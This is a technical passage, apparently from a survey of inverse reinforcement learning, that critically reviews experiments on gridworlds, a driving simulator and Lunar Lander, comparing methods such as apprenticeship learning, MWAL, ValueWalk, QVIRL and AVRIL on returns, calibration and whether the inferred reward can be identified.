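Abbeel and Ng first gave the algorithm the expert's exact feature expectations and tracked the distance to them over 30 rounds, averaging the results of 40 runs. The projection version converged slightly faster than the other version.

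They then estimated the feature expectations from between 1 and 100,000 demonstrations, and compared the apprentice's return with that of three methods that imitate the expert directly. The first copied the expert's action in any cell that appeared in the demonstrations and moved at random elsewhere. The second always took the expert's most frequent action in each region, and the third chose actions at random in the same proportions as the expert did there.

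Across 20 boards, the apprentice's average return came close to the expert's after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the other methods needed. It needed fewer still when Abbeel and Ng specified which regions had rewards, but not how large they were. The region-wide rules beat cell-by-cell copying at first, but they never reached the expert's level because the best direction can vary within a region. Cell-by-cell copying doesn't have this limit, but it needs data on the expert's actions across 16,384 cells, whereas the IRL method only has to estimate 64 totals.

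This is good evidence that a compact reward can reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but the comparison favours the IRL method in several ways. The method had the exact transitions and could compute optimal policies from them, and its features were the same ones that defined the true reward. Abbeel and Ng also scored the best policy on the method's list, but choosing it requires the true reward, which an apprentice wouldn't have. They knew the true weights but reported only feature distances and returns, so the experiment doesn't show how close the inferred weights came to them.

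Abbeel and Ng thought that sparse random rewards produced fairly rich optimal policies. Ratia and colleagues disagreed after running preliminary tests. They argued that random rewards give a gridworld little structure, so a method can do well just by finding the goal. No region in Abbeel and Ng's gridworlds has a negative reward, so a wrong move wastes time but never causes a disaster like the crash in the commute example.

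### The car simulator

The driving test had no true reward. The car travelled along a three-lane highway at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. It could drive in any lane or on the grass on either side. Because it could not slow down, it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a collision. Five features recorded which lane or strip of grass the car was on, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane, where zero meant a collision.

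One of the two researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each:

- **Nice:** avoid collisions above all, then prefer the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to the grass.
- **Nasty:** hit as many cars as possible.
- **Right lane nice:** stay in the right lane, but go onto the grass to avoid hitting cars.
- **Right lane nasty:** drive on the grass on the right, but come back onto the road to hit cars in the right lane.
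- **Middle lane:** stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars.

For each style, Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 rounds and chose a policy by inspection. The table gives the demonstrator's feature expectations, then the apprentice's, and, in brackets, the weights that produced the apprentice's policy. The lane figures can be read as shares of driving time, since they add up to 1 when the grass on the left is included, where neither driver spent appreciable time.

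| Style | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Grass on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.00, 0.00 (−0.077) | 0.13, 0.09 (0.008) | 0.20, 0.23 (0.008) | 0.60, 0.60 (0.032) | 0.07, 0.08 (−0.004) |
| Nasty | 0.12, 0.13 (0.234) | 0.06, 0.10 (0.009) | 0.47, 0.32 (0.049) | 0.47, 0.58 (0.058) | 0.00, 0.00 (−0.006) |
| Right lane nice | 0.00, 0.00 (−0.106) | 0.00, 0.00 (−0.057) | 0.00, 0.00 (−0.039) | 0.71, 0.74 (0.093) | 0.29, 0.26 (0.008) |
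| Right lane nasty | 0.06, 0.06 (0.108) | 0.00, 0.00 (−0.049) | 0.00, 0.00 (−0.067) | 0.29, 0.27 (0.059) | 0.71, 0.73 (0.056) |
| Middle lane | 0.06, 0.05 (0.009) | 0.00, 0.00 (−0.277) | 1.00, 1.00 (0.813) | 0.00, 0.00 (−0.510) | 0.00, 0.00 (−0.015) |

Abbeel and Ng concluded that the algorithm had qualitatively mimicked every style, and they posted videos so that others could judge. The table mostly supports their conclusion. The largest gap is in the nasty style, where the apprentice spent 32% of its time in the middle lane and the demonstrator 47%. The apprentice also hit cars slightly more often. If the aim was to hit as many cars as possible, the apprentice may have done better than the demonstrator, but its extra collisions still count as error in the feature distance.

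The feature totals don't capture everything about a driving style. Abbeel and Ng say in their introduction that drivers care about not changing lanes too often, yet none of the 15 features records lane changes. An apprentice that swerved constantly could match the totals in the table as well as a smooth driver. The videos would reveal the swerving, but the researchers chose by eye from about 30 policies, so the resemblance is partly a result of their selection.

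Abbeel and Ng stress that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, but add that the values generally make intuitive sense. The signs of the collision weights do make sense, as they are negative for the two nice styles and positive for the two nasty ones. The finer preferences are less convincing. The nice driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left one, but the two weights are almost identical (0.0078 and 0.0077). Driving on the grass on the left has a weight of −0.044 and on the right only −0.004, although the two sides are described alike. The demonstrator drove onto the grass on the right but never on the left, so the weights may just reflect where this driver happened to go in two minutes.

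In the right lane nasty style, the weights in the table don't match the apprentice's behaviour. They reward collisions and rate the right lane slightly above the grass, so a driver who followed them alone would stay in the right lane and hit every car it caught up with. The apprentice instead spent 73% of its time on the grass, presumably because of the nine weights on the distance to other cars, which the table leaves out.

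### How later researchers used the two tests

Several papers used a smaller gridworld but still divided it into regions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017) used 16 by 16 cells in regions of 2 by 2, with the same rule for drawing random rewards, to study how many demonstrations a faster IRL method needs. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) used 20 by 20 cells to study a learner that sees only some combinations of the teacher's features and runs the projection algorithm on those.

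Zahavy and colleagues tested a faster variant of the projection algorithm on a 5 by 5 grid and a three-lane driving simulator. They scored it only by the distance between the learner's feature expectations and the expert's. This is a reasonable way to compare how quickly two algorithms match the expert's feature expectations, but it doesn't show whether matching them is a good goal.

Syed and Schapire's version of the car simulator had three features, for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One of their experts drove slowly while trying to hit cars and leave the road. This expert had 2.23 collisions and left the road 8 times per second. The projection algorithm's apprentice produced the same figures, a perfect result by the standard of feature matching. Syed and Schapire's own algorithm, MWAL, produced an apprentice that drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left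 the road.

MWAL requires the researcher to say in advance whether each feature is good or bad. It then looks for the policy that beats the expert by the most under the least favourable weights with those signs. The improvement therefore came from the researchers' view that collisions are bad. Even without demonstrations, MWAL produced a driver that went as fast as possible without risking a collision. When the researcher is unsure of the signs and includes each feature together with its negative, MWAL copies the expert too. The projection algorithm's apprentice would have better suited an expert who wanted to hit cars, and the same kind of copying counted as a success in Abbeel and Ng's nasty style.

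An expert's feature expectations also reflect its habits. Audiffren, Valko and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a four-lane highway where the expert kept to the left, although the true reward penalised only collisions and leaving the road. One of their features is whether a car is on the left or the right, so an apprentice that matches the expert has to keep left too, even when moving right would be safer. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also ran Abbeel and Ng's algorithm on a highway, and showed the resulting driver on a stretch of road they had not used in training.

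Ratia and colleagues designed gridworlds with more structure, including one where the agent has to follow a narrow passage past a pit. MWAL and two methods that fit the expert's actions directly all scored above 0.95, against the expert's 0.996. But matching features, as MWAL does, works only if the researcher can compute feature expectations accurately. When the experimenters saved time by calculating them only one step ahead, MWAL no longer found a sensible policy, while the other two methods did almost as well as before. In their sailing task, MWAL's return ranged from −395 to −16,814 depending on how they calculated feature expectations.

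The clearest case of unreliable weights is in Castro, Li and Zhang's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019). They used a 16 by 16 grid with one feature per cell, so the weights were the inferred reward. Even rows were better than odd rows, but the optimal policy didn't show this. When they ran Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the weights varied greatly with the random initial policy, and the apprentice showed no preference for even rows.

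The paper by Castro and colleagues is weak evidence by itself. They wrote it in 2011, a conference rejected it, and they posted it almost unchanged in 2019, with a preface in which Castro says he would not submit it for review in that form. But its result is unsurprising, because the algorithm's first weights point from the starting policy to the expert. In the road example, starting from (2, 5) gives weights that reward the right-hand lane, and starting from (8, 1) gives weights that penalise it.

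Castro and colleagues also report that their own method, which learns from demonstrators of different skill, had an advantage of at least 20% in return. This is harder to explain. With a feature for every cell, an apprentice that matched the expert's feature expectations would have scored as well as the expert. Perhaps Abbeel and Ng's algorithm stopped too early, or Castro and colleagues scored a single policy instead of the mixture. Their method did recover the preference for even rows, but it had also seen three worse demonstrators, two of which followed the odd rows.

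## Small random gridworlds where the inference can be checked

Abbeel and Ng scored the apprentice in their gridworld but not the inferred weights. On a smaller board, a researcher can test the inference itself. With 64 squares and known transitions, she can plan exactly, so a low return can't result from poor planning. She can also use sampling to approximate the correct reward posterior, the distribution over rewards that follows from the prior and the demonstrations. A few short demonstrations can't determine the reward of a square that the expert never visited. A good method should assign that reward the same uncertainty as the correct posterior does.

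Bajgar and colleagues ran this check on QVIRL (Q-based variational IRL), the Bayesian method they introduced in 2026. They compared QVIRL and AVRIL with a slower sampling method called ValueWalk.

### Three routes to a posterior

All three methods assume a Boltzmann-rational expert. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the demonstrations under each candidate reward, and this depends on the Q-values. Getting from a reward to its Q-values means solving a planning problem, perhaps thousands of times. The reverse step needs only a subtraction:

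$$R(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\left[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

In the four-cell corridor, moving right has a Q-value of 9 in cell 2 and 10 in cell 3. The reward for moving right from cell 2 is therefore 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Moving right from cell 3 ends the episode, so its reward equals its Q-value of 10.

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built the ValueWalk algorithm on this step. It proposes a set of Q-values and gets the rewards from them by subtraction. It scores the rewards by the prior and the Q-values by how well they explain the expert's choices, then uses these scores to decide whether to keep the proposal. Over a long run, the rewards it keeps are a sample from the correct posterior. PolicyWalk, an older algorithm, proposes rewards instead and has to plan for each proposal. On a grid of 9 squares,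 statistical tests found no significant difference between the two methods' samples. On 144 squares, PolicyWalk took 246 seconds per effectively independent sample and ValueWalk took 0.77. ValueWalk is therefore fast enough to serve as the reference on a hundred grids of 64 squares, although its samples were compared with PolicyWalk's only on the 9-square grid.

QVIRL doesn't sample during training. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the Q-values, with a mean and a standard deviation for each and correlations between them. The expert's predicted choices then have to allow for uncertainty about the Q-values, which QVIRL does with an approximation:

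$$p(a\mid s)\approx\left(\sum_{a'}\exp\left(-\frac{\beta(\mu_a-\mu_{a'})}{\sqrt{1+3\beta^2v_{aa'}/\pi^2}}\right)\right)^{-1}.$$

Here $\mu_a$ is the mean Q-value of action $a$, and $v_{aa'}$ is the variance of the difference between two actions' Q-values. If two actions' mean Q-values differ by 1 and $\beta=2$, a standard deviation of 2 in the difference lowers the predicted probability of the better action from 88% to 70%.

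QVIRL then gets the rewards by subtraction. The largest of several Gaussian variables isn't itself Gaussian, so QVIRL replaces it with a Gaussian of about the same mean and variance, using a method that Clark published in 1961. The resulting reward posterior $q(R)$ is Gaussian too, and training minimises

$$-\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal D}\log p(a\mid s)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(R)\,\Vert\,p(R)\big).$$

The first term favours Q-values that explain the expert's choices. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior is from the prior $p(R)$ and stops it from moving further than those choices justify.

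Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed AVRIL mainly for medical records, since nobody can try out unfinished policies on patients. AVRIL fits a Gaussian to each reward but learns only one set of Q-values. It maximises

$$\sum\log\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(R)\,\Vert\,p(R)\big)+\lambda\sum\log q\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma Q(s',a')\big).$$

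Optimising the first term alone would be behavioural cloning. The last term, with weight $\lambda$, makes the reward implied by the Q-values likely under the posterior. Chan and van der Schaar themselves describe learning one set of Q-values for a whole distribution of rewards as "theoretically suspect".

As a result, $\lambda$ can determine how narrow the posterior is. Suppose the demonstrations have no bearing on a square whose prior has mean 0 and variance 1. The correct posterior for that square is the prior. But if the last two terms of AVRIL's objective each count the square once, the objective is highest at a variance of $1-\lambda$, so a larger weight narrows the posterior without any evidence from the demonstrations.

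Chan and van der Schaar's own gridworld check could not have revealed this. They drew the posterior's standard deviation as a rescaled heat map and found it was largest where the expert had spent the least time. That is the right pattern, but a rescaled map doesn't show whether the standard deviations are the right size.

### One hundred random grids

Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 8-by-8 grids. Each square got a reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3. Each square also had a 10% chance of ending the episode, and the 10% of squares with the highest rewards always ended it. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, and 10% of the time it took a random action instead. Episodes could start anywhere, and the discount factor was 0.9. For each grid, an expert with $\beta=2$ gave five demonstrations of at most five steps.

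All the methods were given the transitions and the value of $\beta$, and their prior was the distribution that generated the rewards. AVRIL was designed to work without transitions, so Bajgar and colleagues adapted it to use them. They also chose its $\lambda$ by comparing its posterior with ValueWalk's on ten extra grids, an advantage QVIRL didn't have.

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
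| Distance from ValueWalk's reward posterior | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
| Log-density of the true reward | −2.432 | −2.437 | −7.568 |
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probability inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Distance from ValueWalk's action predictions | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |
| Normalised return | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

The first row gives the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability must be moved to turn one posterior into the other. It is in units of reward, so AVRIL's 1.7 is more than half the standard deviation of the rewards. The log-density is high if the posterior puts much of its probability near the true reward, and very low if the posterior is narrow and far from it.

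The next two rows measure calibration. A method's 90% intervals should contain the true reward about 90% of the time. AVRIL's contain it only about half the time, so a researcher who relied on them would be badly overconfident.

Good calibration doesn't show that a method has learned much, though. A method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also be right 90% of the time, because the rewards came from that prior. Its average log-density would be about −2.52, only 0.09 worse than ValueWalk's. Twenty-five observed moves leave most rewards almost as uncertain as before. QVIRL's returns and its small distance from ValueWalk are the evidence that it learned what it could from the demonstrations.

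ValueWalk is also an imperfect reference. About half the squares that end an episode do so because their rewards are high, and the methods are given the locations of these squares. But the prior treats all squares alike, so ValueWalk approximates the correct posterior for a slightly wrong model. This may be why its intervals contain the true reward slightly less than 90% of the time.

### Similar predictions and very different returns

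The table's fifth row gives the total variation distance, the share of probability that two sets of predictions place on different actions. By this measure AVRIL is almost as close to ValueWalk as QVIRL is, but AVRIL's normalised return is −22.2, which is worse than acting at random.

These returns come from new policies planned on each method's average reward. AVRIL's apprentice normally acts on its Q-values instead, so the return of −22.2 is evidence about its inferred reward, and its usual policy might have done better. Like action agreement in the commute example, the total variation distance does not measure how serious a mistake is.

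Bajgar and colleagues don't explain why AVRIL scored below random. One possible reason is that the agent can stay in place. A policy that settles on a square with negative reward keeps receiving that reward, while a random policy soon moves away. AVRIL's results in bad cases fit this guess. When they scored the policies under rewards drawn from ValueWalk's posterior and averaged the worst 10% of cases, AVRIL got −86.3 and the random policy −17.1.

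Even ValueWalk scored only 75.4, because the demonstrations covered so little of the grid. They reached at most 25 of the 64 squares, but the apprentice could start on any of the 64. The best square nearby may be one that the expert never entered, and an apprentice that expects −1 from an unknown square has no reason to go there. A score of 100 is what an agent that already knows the reward would get. Without knowing the reward, one would expect that agent's policy to do worse than ValueWalk's. Averaged over ValueWalk's posterior, on the same scale, it scores 64.0, while ValueWalk's policy scores 112.1. QVIRL's 70.8 is therefore better compared with 75.4 than with 100.

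A posterior also lets an apprentice be cautious. In a small example, Bajgar and colleagues gave QVIRL one demonstration on a board with a single unknown square on the shortest route to the goal. An apprentice that planned with the average reward went through the unknown square, while one that subtracted two standard deviations from that average went around it.

Bajgar and colleagues also trained cautious policies on the 100 grids to do well in the worst 10% of cases under each method's posterior. In the worst cases under ValueWalk's posterior, QVIRL's average rose only from 49.0 to 49.7, while ValueWalk's cautious policy scored 62.1. QVIRL's true return fell to 66.9. They conclude that QVIRL is less accurate about extreme rewards than about average ones. AVRIL's true return rose to 36.7, still about half that of the other two methods.

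The posterior can also guide the choice of the next demonstration. In another test, the researchers used each method's uncertainty to choose the expert's starting square for up to 30 queries. The apprentice improved almost as quickly with QVIRL as with ValueWalk, but with AVRIL it stopped improving after about ten queries. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already reported that one variational method, which fits a simple distribution instead of sampling, gave uncertainty estimates too unreliable for this purpose.

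### Nine squares

A 3 by 3 grid shows more clearly what went wrong with AVRIL. The agent starts in the top left corner, and the goal, which gives a reward of 100, is in the top right. The square between them carries a penalty of 30, so the expert goes around it through the middle of the grid. The prior for each reward had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 66, and each method received five demonstrations.

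AVRIL's Q-values stayed close to zero, although its action predictions fit the demonstrations. The Boltzmann formula depends only on differences between the Q-values in a state, and small differences are enough to fit the expert's choices. With $\beta=1$ and two actions, a difference of 5 gives the better action a probability of 99.3%. Fitting those choices therefore doesn't require Q-values near 100, and the prior pulls the rewards towards zero.

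With $\lambda=0.2$, AVRIL's standard deviation for the reward was below 0.2 in five of the nine squares. Judging by ValueWalk's samples, it should have been between 40 and 64, hardly smaller than the prior's. With $\lambda=0.5$, AVRIL's standard deviation fell below 0.001 in eight squares, and with $\lambda=0.1$ its posterior was almost the same as the prior. Chan and van der Schaar's paper gives no advice on choosing $\lambda$, and a researcher without a reference posterior would have no obvious way to find the right value.

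QVIRL's posterior for the values of the squares was close to ValueWalk's. Its reward posterior fit less well because several of the correct distributions were skewed, and a Gaussian is always symmetric. The means and standard deviations were still roughly right.

In the ValueWalk paper, Bajgar and colleagues had used a similar board with a goal worth only 10. The original version of AVRIL, which doesn't use the transitions, gave the penalty square a reward no lower than most others because no demonstration had entered it. A method that uses the transitions can infer from the expert's detour that the square has a low reward, and a version of AVRIL that used them did so.

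ValueWalk's posterior also included some mildly negative rewards for the goal, but only in combination with negative rewards elsewhere. The expert might be heading for the goal because it is rewarding or to escape negative rewards elsewhere, and the posterior allows for both explanations. The corridor example has the same ambiguity, between the true reward and the move penalty.

### When wrong assumptions improve the actions

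In these tests the methods were given the expert's true rationality, $\beta$. Bajgar and colleagues also tested QVIRL with the wrong $\beta$. They chose four values, ranging from random to optimal behaviour, and tried every combination of true and assumed value on 30 random seeds. With little data, QVIRL did best when the assumed $\beta$ was lower than the true one. In general, underestimating $\beta$ slightly was safer than overestimating it.

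This test scored the apprentice by comparing the probability it gave to the optimal action with the probability the demonstrator gave to it. The score is a poor measure of how accurate the inferred reward is, because $\beta$ and the size of the rewards can compensate for each other, as in the corridor. A cautious assumption about $\beta$ can therefore improve the predicted actions while making the rewards less accurate.

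The same thing can happen with the discount factor. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that an apprentice can act more like the expert when the researcher assumes a discount factor smaller than the expert's, as if the expert looked less far ahead. They used two gridworlds, with 100 and 225 squares, and two "objectworlds", in which the reward depends on nearby objects. The true discount factor was 0.99. For each of 20 smaller values, they ran two standard IRL methods, based on linear programming and maximum entropy, and counted the states in which the apprentice's action differed from the expert's.

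The best discount factor was below 0.99 for both methods, in all four tasks and with every amount of data. With few demonstrations, the number of errors usually fell at first as the discount factor rose, then climbed steeply. The researchers could find a good value without knowing the expert's full policy by training on 80% of the demonstrations and counting errors on the rest.

Xu and colleagues explain this as overfitting. An agent that looks further ahead has more possible optimal policies, so a method with little data is more likely to choose a wrong one that happens to fit. They prove that the loss is at most the sum of two errors. The first comes from limited data and grows with the assumed discount factor. The second comes from looking less far ahead than the expert and shrinks as the assumed discount factor rises. But when the true discount factor is 0.99 and the assumed one is 0.9,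 the bound on the second error alone is 90% of the largest possible return. The theorem makes the pattern plausible, but it is too loose to help choose a discount factor.

The proof also relies on only one policy being optimal when the discount factor is 0. That appears to require fixing in advance which action has the highest immediate reward in each state. If the reward can vary freely with the action, a researcher can reproduce any expert policy at a discount factor of 0 by rewarding the expert's action in every state. The linear programming method seems to do something like this when there is plenty of data. Xu and colleagues found that it then made few errors even at very small discount factors, because it could match the expert's actions one step at a time.

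The experiments are good evidence that a shorter horizon can make the apprentice act more like the expert, but they don't show that it brings the inferred reward closer to the true one. A reward that produces the expert's actions at a discount factor of 0.6 may produce quite different actions at 0.99.

### Certainty about the reward and certainty about what to do

If one action earns either 5 or 7 and the only alternative earns 1, the first action is the right choice even though its reward is uncertain. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) therefore measured uncertainty about the reward separately from the apprentice's performance. They used the entropy of the posterior for the former, which is lower when the posterior is more concentrated, and regret for the latter. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately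 correct" and here describes a policy whose regret is below a chosen limit with a chosen probability, according to the posterior.

In their experiments, the researchers could repeatedly ask the expert what it would do, and they compared rules for choosing the next question. One rule is meant to reveal as much as possible about the reward. Another is meant to find serious mistakes in the apprentice's policy, and it gives more weight to squares that the apprentice visits often.

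On 10 by 10 grids where every episode began in one of two squares, the second rule produced an apprentice with zero regret by the 50th question. The reward rule reduced the entropy well, but its apprentice had clearly higher regret. A good policy starting from those two squares leaves much of the board unvisited, so learning the rewards there doesn't improve it. On 8 by 8 grids where episodes could start anywhere, both rules did about equally well on both measures. There were only 16 random grids of each kind, but the explanation is simple enough to make the contrast believable.

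Asking the expert what to do wherever their action is hardest to predict can be a very bad strategy. One of the gridworlds had a "jail", a square the agent can never leave, where all actions are equally good. The expert's choice there is always random, so a learner using this strategy kept asking about the jail and learned nothing useful.

In the PAC paper, Bajgar and colleagues also proved a limit on the average number of questions their approach needs. For 100 squares, five actions, a discount factor of 0.9, $\beta=4$, and a 10% chance of a regret above 0.1, the limit is about nine trillion questions. The proof covers a version of the second rule that doesn't weight squares by how often the apprentice visits them. On the 10 by 10 grids, that version did no better than the reward rule.

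### Matching the choices without identifying the reward

econirl's *Gridworld navigation*, part of the documentation of a software package, describes a test in which nearly perfect predictions say very little about the reward. It uses an 8 by 8 grid with five actions and 500 simulated agents, which all start in one corner and walk towards a goal in the opposite one. The reward has three weights: −0.1 for each step before the goal, 10 for reaching the goal, and 0.1 for a penalty that grows with the distance from it.

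NFXP, a method from econometrics that solves the planning problem for each candidate reward, matched the true choice probabilities to within a total variation distance of 0.0004. A maximum-entropy IRL method averaged 0.36 and an adversarial one 0.62. NFXP had an advantage because it fitted the same kind of model that had generated the data. The comparison also had only three repetitions, and the maximum-entropy method's policy collapsed in one of them.

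Despite NFXP's excellent fit, econirl doesn't report the estimated weights, because, according to its documentation, the agents' choices identify only one of the three directions in which the reward can vary. The documentation attributes this to the step and distance terms, which are the same for every action in a square and so cancel out of every choice probability.

That claim is too strong. These terms cancel when the agent compares immediate rewards, but they also affect the value of the next square. An agent that cared only about the distance penalty would still walk towards the goal. In this test, though, one square's difference in distance changes the reward by only about 0.006, which is far smaller than the random variation in the agents' choices. The distance weight is therefore very hard to estimate, even if it is identifiable in principle.

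The step and goal weights have a more basic problem. Under the formula as written, an agent that has reached the goal collects the bonus again in every later period. Raising the step weight by 1 and the goal weight by the discount factor therefore adds the same amount to the return of every route, whether or not it reaches the goal. This change is potential shaping, so observing any number of agents could not distinguish the new weights from the original ones.

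### What larger tasks don't offer

The strict check depends on conditions that rarely hold outside small gridworlds. In these gridworlds the transitions are known, so QVIRL can average over all possible next states. In larger environments, Bajgar and colleagues usually replace that average with a single observed next state, which is exact only if moves have no random outcomes. They also compare the posterior with the prior at a sample of states instead of all of them. They criticise AVRIL's sensitivity to $\lambda$ and say that QVIRL has no such parameter. That is true in gridworlds, but the version for continuous states needs a weight on the comparison with the prior, although this weight plays a different role from $\lambda$.

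A reference posterior also becomes slow to compute. In the earlier paper by Bajgar and colleagues, ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours on simple control tasks, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes. When they later tested QVIRL on Lunar Lander, highway driving and Atari games, they reported returns and held-out action likelihoods but no comparison with a reference posterior.

With human experts, the hardest condition to meet is that the prior matches the distribution of true rewards. If it does, and the expert's behaviour fits the model, the correct posterior's 90% intervals contain the true reward 90% of the time. But if the true rewards had a standard deviation of 30 and the prior's was 3, the 90% interval for a square that the demonstrations gave no information about would run from about −5.9 to 3.9. It would contain the true reward only 13% of the time, even if the method computed the posterior exactly.

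## Lunar Lander

Researchers can compute a reference posterior for a board of 64 squares, but they can't easily do so for Lunar Lander, which has infinitely many states. They usually judge a method by how well its apprentice lands. This is a weaker check because very different rewards can produce good landings, and researchers don't all define a good landing the same way.

### The task and its built-in reward

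A spacecraft starts near the top of the screen and has to come to rest on a pad between two flags. The state consists of eight numbers: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, angle, speed of rotation, and whether each of the two legs is touching the ground. In the discrete version of the task, the agent can fire the main, left or right engine, or do nothing. A successful landing typically takes about 200 steps (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2025, *Sample-Efficient Behavior Cloning Using General Domain Knowledge*). The episode stops after 1,000 steps if the craft is still in the air.

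The built-in reward has eight parts, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives their weights. Three parts are the changes in speed, tilt and distance from the pad since the previous step, each multiplied by −100, so the agent gains points by slowing down, straightening up and getting closer. It also gains 10 points when a leg touches the ground, and loses them if the leg lifts off again. It loses 0.3 points for each step with the main engine on and 0.03 for each step with a side engine on. A safe landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100.

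Without discounting, the changes in distance, speed and tilt add up to the difference between their values at the start and end of the flight, whatever happens in between. Like potential shaping, this guides the agent towards the pad without rewarding it for flying in circles. Hovering isn't rewarded either, since an agent that runs the main engine half the time loses 150 points over 1,000 steps in the air.

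Bajgar and colleagues give a return of 200 as the threshold for a solved episode and about 270 as expert performance. A safe landing on both legs earns 120 points. To reach 200, the lander must earn the other 80, after fuel penalties, by ending closer to the pad, slower and more upright than it started.

### Return and likelihood with few demonstrations

Bajgar and colleagues used the discrete version to test QVIRL, their method for inferring a distribution over Q-values and rewards. They trained an expert by reinforcement learning on the built-in reward, then had it choose actions by the Boltzmann formula with $\beta=3$. They recorded 1,000 flights and divided 800 of them into ten training sets of 80. They ran each method ten times, once on each set or on a smaller sample from it.

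The Lunar Lander experiment compared QVIRL with behavioural cloning, AVRIL and IQ-Learn, an imitation method that learns a single set of Q-values. It also included an ensemble of IQ-Learn models, to test whether combining several models would provide the same benefits as QVIRL's uncertainty estimates. QVIRL reached the expert's level with fewer demonstrations than the other methods, and its results varied less from run to run. By 15 demonstrations, every method had reached that level.

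Fifteen flights of about 200 steps each contain some 3,000 of the expert's choices, so it isn't surprising that behavioural cloning, which simply copies those choices, works with that much data. Its apprentice lands as well as the others, so an expert-level return in this test isn't evidence about the inferred reward.

Once all the apprentices land reliably, the remaining differences in return are also hard to interpret, because a small gap could come from occasional crashes or from slightly wasteful use of the engine. If one landing in 50 becomes a crash, the average return falls by at least 4 points, since a penalty of 100 replaces a bonus of 100. Keeping the main engine on for 13 more steps in every flight lowers the average by about the same amount.

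Held-out action likelihood separated the methods earlier than return did. QVIRL predicted the expert's choices on unseen flights well after a single demonstration, while the other methods overfitted at first and caught up with more data. Likelihood can reveal differences that return misses. Suppose a method assigns probability 0.001 to an action that the expert then takes. This lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, as much as 24 choices to which it assigns 0.75. But the lander may fly just as well if the action the method prefers has nearly the same consequences as the expert's.

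QVIRL makes less confident predictions where its Q-values are uncertain, which protects it from such penalties when it learns from only one flight. Bajgar and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of a better posterior. That interpretation is reasonable for the differences between Q-values, but AVRIL's results in the gridworlds show that good action predictions are weaker evidence about the rewards.

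The highest achievable likelihood also depends on the expert. With $\beta=3$ and two actions whose Q-values differ by 0.1, the expert takes the better one only 57% of the time. Even a method with the expert's exact Q-values would average a log-likelihood of −0.68 on such choices, so a researcher should compare the score with that maximum, not with zero.

### Choosing what to ask the expert

The researchers also tested whether QVIRL's uncertainty helps choose new demonstrations. They modified the simulator to place the lander in any state. QVIRL began with one complete flight. It then repeatedly picked a starting state from 100 candidates, and the expert flew ten steps from there. Twenty queries provide about as much data as one ordinary landing.

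They tried two rules for choosing the state. One chooses the state expected to reveal most about the reward, and the other chooses a state to reduce the risk of a large regret. Over ten runs, both did substantially better than choosing states at random.

This is better evidence for the uncertainty estimates than the returns alone, because poor estimates would give no advantage over random choice. But random choice was the only alternative tested, and all the candidates came from the expert's own flights. If the expert never tumbles, the experiment doesn't show whether QVIRL can choose useful queries about a lander that is already tumbling.

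### When the episode ends

Landing and crashing both end the episode, after which the agent receives no more reward. An inferred reward that is slightly too low or too high at every step can therefore go badly wrong.

Suppose the inferred reward is only −0.1 per step. A lander that crashes at step 80 gets −8, while one that lands at step 250 gets −25, so crashing is better. The move penalty caused the same problem in the corridor with the pit. If the reward is +0.1 per step instead, landing at step 250 earns 25 and hovering until the limit of 1,000 steps earns 100. Discounting narrows these gaps but doesn't reverse them. With a discount factor of 0.99, the crash gets about −5.5 and the landing −9.2 under the penalty, while the landing gets 9.2 and hovering gets 10 under the bonus.

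Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, pointed out that adversarial imitation methods often have this bias built in. The apprentice's reward depends on $D$, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert. Two common choices of reward are $-\log(1-D)$, which is always positive, and $\log D$, which is always negative.

If a lander imitates the expert perfectly, the discriminator cannot distinguish the two and outputs $D=0.5$. A perfect 250-step landing then earns 173 under the positive reward. Hovering is much less like the expert, with $D=0.2$ for example, but earns 223 over 1,000 steps. Under the negative reward, the perfect landing gets −173, while a clumsy crash at step 80, also with $D=0.2$, gets −129. In both cases the apprentice learns the worse behaviour, even though the discriminator's output is sensible at every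 step.

A method that gives a positive reward at each step can appear to work if researchers test it only on tasks where longer episodes are better. The reward helps an apprentice that has to stay upright as long as possible, even if the discriminator has learned nothing. Lunar Lander is a more demanding test because the agent has to end the episode correctly.

Kostrikov and colleagues proposed adding a state that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. The method learns a reward for this state from the demonstrations instead of implicitly setting it to zero. As in the corridor, if the same constant reward continues after the episode ends, the agent gains nothing by crashing early or by hovering. The difference in reward between a landing and a crash must then come from the steps that lead up to each.

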